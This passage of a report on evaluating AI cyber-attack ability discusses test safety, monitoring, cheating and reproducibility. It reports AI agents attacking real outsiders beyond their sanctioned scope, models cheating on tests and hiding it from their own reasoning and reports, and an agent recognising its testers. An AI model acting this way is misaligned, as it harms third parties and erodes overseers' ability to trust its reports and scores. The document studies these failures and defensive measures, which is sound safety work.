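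Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that last question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, which was true in the recreated test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other models. These findings make it harder to explain the July incident as an honest mistake about what was real.

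Developers have disclosed related incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which the company's models got into other organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet access.

### Shortcuts and scores

Agents also break rules in ways that affect only the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model examined sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in cyber tests, and that the models didn't reliably admit this when asked.

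A successful shortcut can make a model look more capable than it is. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted one in 14.1% of runs. If all those attempts had worked and reviewers had missed them, its success rate would have risen by up to 14 percentage points. AISI reviews the records by hand before publishing scores, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. The review takes time, and AISI expects it to get harder as models improve.

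A planner's action set isn't enough to determine which actions count as cheating. In ExploitGym, agents often captured the flag through a flaw that the researchers hadn't given them, which took real skill. An agent that takes the flag from the scoring software also acts outside the action set, but it shows something quite different. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs a written scope that lists the systems an agent may attack, like the one a penetration tester and client agree on before work starts.

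### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing. It had made the three changes promised in its incident report. All three could affect the scores as well as the risk:

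| Change | Problem in July | Possible effect on a model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter control of internet access | Agents could use the open internet to act against outsiders | Lower, if the agent needs outside tools or would have looked up the answer |
| Monitoring during each run | Staff learned of the actions only afterwards | Lower, if the monitor stops runs that would have succeeded |
| A review of how tests and their environments are designed | Some tasks appeared impossible within the rules | Higher, if fewer runs fail because of a setup error |

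The review of test design includes extra checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Setup errors can make a test too easy as well as too hard, as the one on Zero Energy did.

A planner could help with these checks. The evaluator would give it only the information in the agent's instructions, plus the actions needed for the intended route. If it returned "no plan", something would be missing. In the four-machine example, suppose both routes require a password that the agent can't discover and the instructions leave it out. The evaluator would learn of the problem before any agent started looking for a way around it. The planner would miss errors that its model left out, so someone would still have to try the route on the real range.

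### The case for realistic conditions

AISI allowed internet access because it wanted to test models under conditions that "reflect what a capable human attacker could do". Real attackers download tools, read about flaws and look up unfamiliar error messages. If an agent can't do any of this, it may fail at a step that would hardly delay a criminal using the same model.

Blocking an agent's internet access affects the score in much the same way as removing exploits from a planner's library. The score can drop even though neither the agent's skill nor the network's security has changed.

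Underestimating a model can also put people at risk. Developers and governments use these tests to find dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public, so a score that is too low could lead a developer to release the model with weak safeguards. The resulting harm might be much greater than any harm caused during a test.

This argument is strongest for models that depend on other people's tools. The Astra models built or repaired their own tools on Zero Energy, and Mythos 5 sometimes completed Doing Life without internet access. Isolation probably hides less of these models' ability than it would have hidden in earlier models, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

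An evaluator could use a stored copy of public tools and documentation, instead of a live internet connection, to estimate how much outside material helps an agent. The agent would attack the same range in two sets of runs, one with only its standard tools and one with the copy as well. If it completed 3 of 10 runs without the copy and 6 of 10 with it, outside material might matter a great deal, though ten runs of each would be too few to be confident.

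Access to the open internet can also make a score too high. AISI lists searching online for solutions among the common kinds of cheating. The internet also changes, so an agent tested in June may fail at a step for which someone publishes a tool in July, and the next agent could then do better without being more skilled. Even apart from safety, a stored copy is better than a live connection for keeping the test the same.

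### The case for strict isolation

A penetration test is legitimate because the system's owner has permitted it, but the owner's permission doesn't cover outsiders. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in July had not volunteered to be part of an AI test, and a more accurate score would be a poor reason to involve them.

Unsanctioned action was also too common to dismiss as a rare accident. At the rate seen with Mythos 5, at least one of ten independent runs would include it about 90% of the time (1 − (34/43)¹⁰). The figure for another test could be far lower, since the July conditions were unusual, but the evaluator would only find out by running that test.

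To measure a model's full ability, evaluators usually switch off its safeguards, which only a few groups are allowed to do. The test environment then has to protect the public in their place. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that such environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Instructions to the agent are not enough to keep a test safe. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attacked in situations it had itself described as harmful to real people, which supports this warning. A rule in the instructions may still reduce violations, and it makes clear what counts as one.

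Isolation can fail too. In Anthropic's four incidents, the tests were supposed to be offline but had been connected to the internet by mistake. An agent might also break out of its sandbox, and AISI introduced a separate test for this skill in March 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises evaluators to practise emergency shutdowns and to give agents only short-lived login details that staff can quickly cancel.

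### How monitoring changes the result

Watching each run lets an evaluator step in before an agent does damage. After the July incident, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Later searches can also miss things. When Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, it overlooked a further set in which the model had internet access.

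A monitor has to judge what an agent does and can't rely on what the agent writes about it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that some considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. AISI used another language model to search for cheating, but had to revise this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and the monitor may still have missed some cases.

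False alarms matter more if the monitor can stop a run. If it wrongly flags one action in a thousand, an agent that needs 300 actions would trigger at least one false alarm in 26% of its runs, and an agent that needs 1,000 would do so in 63%. If each alarm ended the run, the agent that needs more actions would lose far more runs, even if both always stayed within the rules. Pausing the run while a person checks the alarm avoids these losses, but someone then has to be available throughout attacks that can last more than 40 hours.

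Even justified stops make an agent's success rate harder to interpret. Suppose an agent completes 4 of 10 runs, fails in 4, and is stopped in the other 2 for trying to leave the test network. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the stopped runs as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. If both stopped runs would have reached the goal, an attacker who didn't care about the rules would have succeeded 60% of the time. The 40% figure is the right measure of success within the rules, but the 60% figure is closer to the danger from misuse. Evaluators should publish the number of stopped runs so that readers can calculate all three figures.

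Tight controls may also make it easier for an agent to recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. An agent that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than it otherwise would.

### Attacks that need people

Real intruders often get in by tricking staff, but deception is especially hard to test safely because an agent that carries out such an attack needs someone to deceive. Several attacks in Boddy and colleagues' insider model worked by misleading Greg, Bob's trusting colleague. The planner could include them without risk because Greg was only a set of facts.

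An evaluator can ask volunteers to play the staff, as Tung and colleagues did when an attack required someone to open a file. The test then includes real people who have consented, but they know an attack is coming and may be more suspicious than ordinary employees or too willing to cooperate. Using volunteers also makes large numbers of runs expensive.

Simulated staff cost less and can't be harmed, but the agent's success rate then depends on how trusting the builders make them. If each simulated employee independently opens 80% of the files it receives, an agent that sends one file to each of three employees will get at least one opened 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). If each opens only 10%, the agent will succeed 27% of the time. The evaluator would need evidence from real workplaces to choose between these rates.

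Simulations are more useful for finding out whether an agent will attack people it was never asked to involve. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the agent concluded that the people weren't real, since Mythos 5 concluded the same about real people in July.

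## Can another group repeat the result?

A result can be repeatable in three senses. The same evaluator may get the same result by rerunning the test. Another group may get it by following the published description. Scores may also stay comparable over the years, so that 60% in 2029 represents the same ability as 60% in 2026.

| Sense | Planner's plan | Executed plan | AI agent's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
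| Same evaluator, same test | Same plan every time | Depends on how reliable the exploits are | Varies from run to run |
| Another group | Needs the planner and the PDDL files | Also needs the attack tool, its exploits and matching old software | Needs the range, the exact model and the software around it |
| Comparable over years | Yes, if someone keeps the files | Only while the old software still runs | Only if the tests, or the models, overlap from year to year |

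### Plans are easier to repeat than attacks

Boddy and colleagues' insider model led to a public problem set in the 2008 International Planning Competition, so other researchers could try their own planners on it. Anyone with the same files, planner and settings can compare plans line by line. Only the planning times should differ, because computers have become faster.

Core Security's planning problems were also fairly easy to obtain. At the end of their 2010 workshop talk, Lucangeli Obes and colleagues offered to email their PDDL files, which had up to 28,000 lines, to anyone who wanted them.

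Executing the plans requires much more. Another group would need Core Impact, a commercial product, with the exploits it contained in 2010. The group would also have to rebuild the link between the planner and the tool without a full description, because Hoffmann wrote that describing Core Security's design in detail would violate confidentiality. The targets would have to run old software that the exploits work against. One exploit in the talk requires Ubuntu Linux 6.06, which came out in 2006.

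The group could use the open-source framework Metasploit instead, but with different exploits it would be running a new experiment. Even a perfect reconstruction couldn't confirm the original success rate, because the researchers didn't publish one.

### Random variation between runs

An AI agent can give different results even when nothing about the test has changed. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who repeated an AI security scan on unchanged code, with the same model, and got a different number of findings. The results differed because of sampling, which means that a language model chooses its output partly at random. If an agent makes L such choices, and the probability of each one turning out the same way twice is at most κ, then the probability of two identical runs is at most κᴸ. For 300 choices and a κ of 99%, this upper limit is about 5%.

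Evaluators rarely need identical runs. Two runs can take different routes to the same server, as long as the success rate stays the same.

A model's result on a single task is less predictable than its total score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes gave two open models ten attempts at each of 79 security puzzles. One model solved 45 of the puzzles (57%) on some attempts but not others. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of those 45, its total score from one attempt at every puzzle would have a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out.

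*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found variation of a similar size in 60,000 agent runs. Scores based on one attempt per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely output. A cyber range is a single long task, so random differences can't average out across tasks, and evaluators need many runs to get a stable rate.

### Why two groups get different scores

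In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes compared code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4%.

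The institutes also got different scores on a reading test, with 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The US team had put more work into its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, and this time there was no error to correct. Each score was valid for the instructions used, so another group can repeat a score only if the institute publishes its instructions.

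Intrusion tests involve more choices of this kind, because an agent also needs tools. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching the agent software to the model could change results by a factor of up to 2.6 in combined attack-and-defence contests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the agent software moved one model's score on customer-service tasks by 27 percentage points, which is four tasks in a test of only 15.

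Seah and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing a single tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect on success. The agents usually found another way to do the same thing, but this could take many more tokens. Without its Python tool, one model used 120 times as many on the 79 puzzles. A group with a small token budget would probably have seen a lower score.

Scoring rules also differ. OpenAI uses its own 15 cyber ranges and counts one as solved if a model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI reports the share of runs that succeed. A model that completes a range in 10% of runs would score 10% under AISI's method but have an 81% chance of passing under OpenAI's (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

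In their long and careful report, Seah and colleagues give the puzzle sets, token limits and settings, but they call the models "Model E" and "Model F", so an outsider doesn't know which ones to test. The report is also inconsistent about which model got worse when its output was more random. The results section names Model E, while the summary of findings names Model F. Readers would need the underlying data to find out which is right.

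### Private ranges and restricted models

Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began with adapted public puzzles but switched to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that defenders use. The change made AISI's tests more informative but harder for others to repeat. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

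Even a full description of a network wouldn't always let another group repeat the result. With a list of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, another group could build a network with the same planted route. But on Zero Energy, an agent's success depends on weaknesses the builders didn't know about, and a second team working from the same design would probably leave different weaknesses.

Another group would also need the same kind of access to the model. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, jointly tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The institutes had tested the closed US models with safeguards disabled. An outside group with a copy of the range could repeat the Kimi K3 runs, because anyone can download that model, but the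 public versions of the US models might refuse the task. The measured gap would then shrink or even reverse, even though the models' abilities had not changed.

Developers decide who gets the less restricted versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many independent organisations work through public interfaces or get brief access before release, which rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. That may be enough time for one test, but not for a second group to check it.

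*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's then-current framework only 25% for its provisions on having outsiders replicate evaluations. OpenAI had promised to work with third parties only if it judged that a model needed deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

### One name, two models

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. In AISI's April report, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. In AISI's next report, a later checkpoint completed it in 6. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities".

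Suppose another group had read the first report, obtained the later checkpoint and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It might have put the difference down to chance or to better agent software. Both explanations are reasonable, and ten runs can't rule them out. The group could consider the change of checkpoint as an explanation only if it knew that its checkpoint was different.

Because two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name, people who disagreed about whether it was better than GPT-5.5 were sometimes talking about different models. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, distinguishes an "early" version from the stronger "April" version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. The early version, which some published comparisons had used, was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend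 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. AISI's report from April doesn't describe the "April" version, which AISI tested later.

Evaluators can avoid this by publishing an exact version label with every score. With an open-weight model, they can also save the weights and rerun the model years later. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to keep the old checkpoint available.

Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can rerun it to fill gaps in the results. AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on The Last Ones with up to 10 million tokens, but gave later models up to 100 million. If the developers withdraw the two older models, AISI can't find out how they would have done with the larger budget. Epoch AI used the GPT-4o result anyway, because the model had clearly stopped making progress well before 10 million tokens. That was sensible, but it wouldn't be safe to do the same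 for a model that was still making progress when its tokens ran out.

### Linking old scores to new ones

The simplest way to make scores comparable over time is to keep the test conditions fixed, as AISI does with the token limit on its short tasks. But evaluators often have good reasons to change a test. OpenAI rebuilt the set-up for its security puzzles between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so Epoch AI treats the older and newer scores as results of separate tests.

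Statistical methods can link different tests if some models have taken more than one. CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would become 91%. Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than other models' because it comes from a single test with 41 tasks.

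Epoch AI combines about fifteen tests into a similar index, and has to judge what a perfect score would be. ExploitGym's researchers privately estimated that only 60–70% of its 898 flaws could be exploited as the test required, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the flaws but 27% of that maximum. Epoch AI found that its results hardly changed with any maximum of 50% or more, so this particular choice is less worrying.

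Evaluators could also keep an open-weight model as a control and run it alongside every new model. If the control's success rate rose from 30% to 50% after AISI moved a range to new equipment, the range would probably have become easier. The control would have to succeed sometimes but not always.

### The dispute over publication

Supporters of openness can point to errors that were found only because evaluators shared their records. The three institutes in the 2024 exercise needed one another's logs to explain a difference in their results on school mathematics, which is far simpler than an intrusion. Seah and colleagues examined transcripts of failed attempts and found faults in the test machines, such as missing files, in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. The scores alone would not have revealed these faults. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the models may have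 been more capable than their scores suggested.

Publishing full runs also lets other groups apply different scoring rules. The full ExploitBench runs are public for most models, so Epoch AI could calculate its own scores from them. For the April version of Mythos Preview, it had to rely on the published averages.

One reason for secrecy is to avoid data contamination. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers tests of models' safeguards, adds that publishing exact prompts and methods may make misuse easier. The danger is more immediate when agents attack real products. Irregular left out the technical details of flaws that GPT-6 Astra had found in widely used software and mobile devices, because some of the flaws might still be present in systems in use. Publishing those transcripts would have made the score more convincing but put people at risk.

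Publishing the design of the Zero Energy range would be less risky than publishing the logs of the 23 successful runs, which contain working attacks. Publishing the design of The Last Ones, however, would reveal the planted route.

Much of the information outsiders lack isn't sensitive. Epoch AI had to read many of AISI's scores off charts, and it left the later checkpoint's Cooling Tower result out of its index because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. AISI could release a table with the steps, tokens and outcome of every run without helping an attacker. The table wouldn't let others repeat the test, but they could use it to check the calculations and combine the results with their own.

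Evaluators can also publish a sample. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a single example question keeps many of the benefits of a private test while showing outsiders what it measures. Outsiders would learn less from one example of a cyber range, where the difficulty lies in linking many steps, but an evaluator could release a whole range once the best models solve it every time. The range would no longer help rank those models, although its techniques might still work against real companies.

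*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing overall results and giving detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. This seems the best general rule for intrusion tests, as long as the evaluator doesn't choose all the reviewers.

### What the compromises have shown

Results on public task collections are the easiest to check. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues published CAIBench, which combines puzzles, contests and cyber ranges, so other groups can run the same tasks with their own agents. But by 2025 the strongest models could solve most of the 23 puzzles in its introductory set.

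Several developers use the same private test, Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that the developers' scores are comparable. Anthropic reported 37% for Mythos 5 and 29% for Mythos Preview, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that combines ten CyScenarioBench challenges with 40 from another Irregular set, so readers need Beam's score on those ten alone to compare it with the other models. Because CyScenarioBench is private, outsiders have to trust Irregular that the tasks are sound.

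Two independent reviewers, AISI and Irregular, used different targets and both found that GPT-6 Astra was much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Their agreement is better evidence of a real improvement than either test alone, because a fault in one range couldn't have affected the other. Neither reviewer repeated the other's test, so the agreement doesn't confirm either score.

Joint testing has mostly shown what makes results differ. CAISI published one set of results for Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, rather than one from each institute, so the exercise couldn't show whether the two institutes would have agreed working separately.

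An institute that takes part in a joint test can't necessarily repeat it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the three published exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. In each one, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Australia ran independent tests in the two later exercises, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them.

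Kenyan researchers wrote new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had the right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. The records may be incomplete, and Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and computing power, under written terms lasting several years. An institute with that access could repeat a surprising result instead of asking the group that first reported it.
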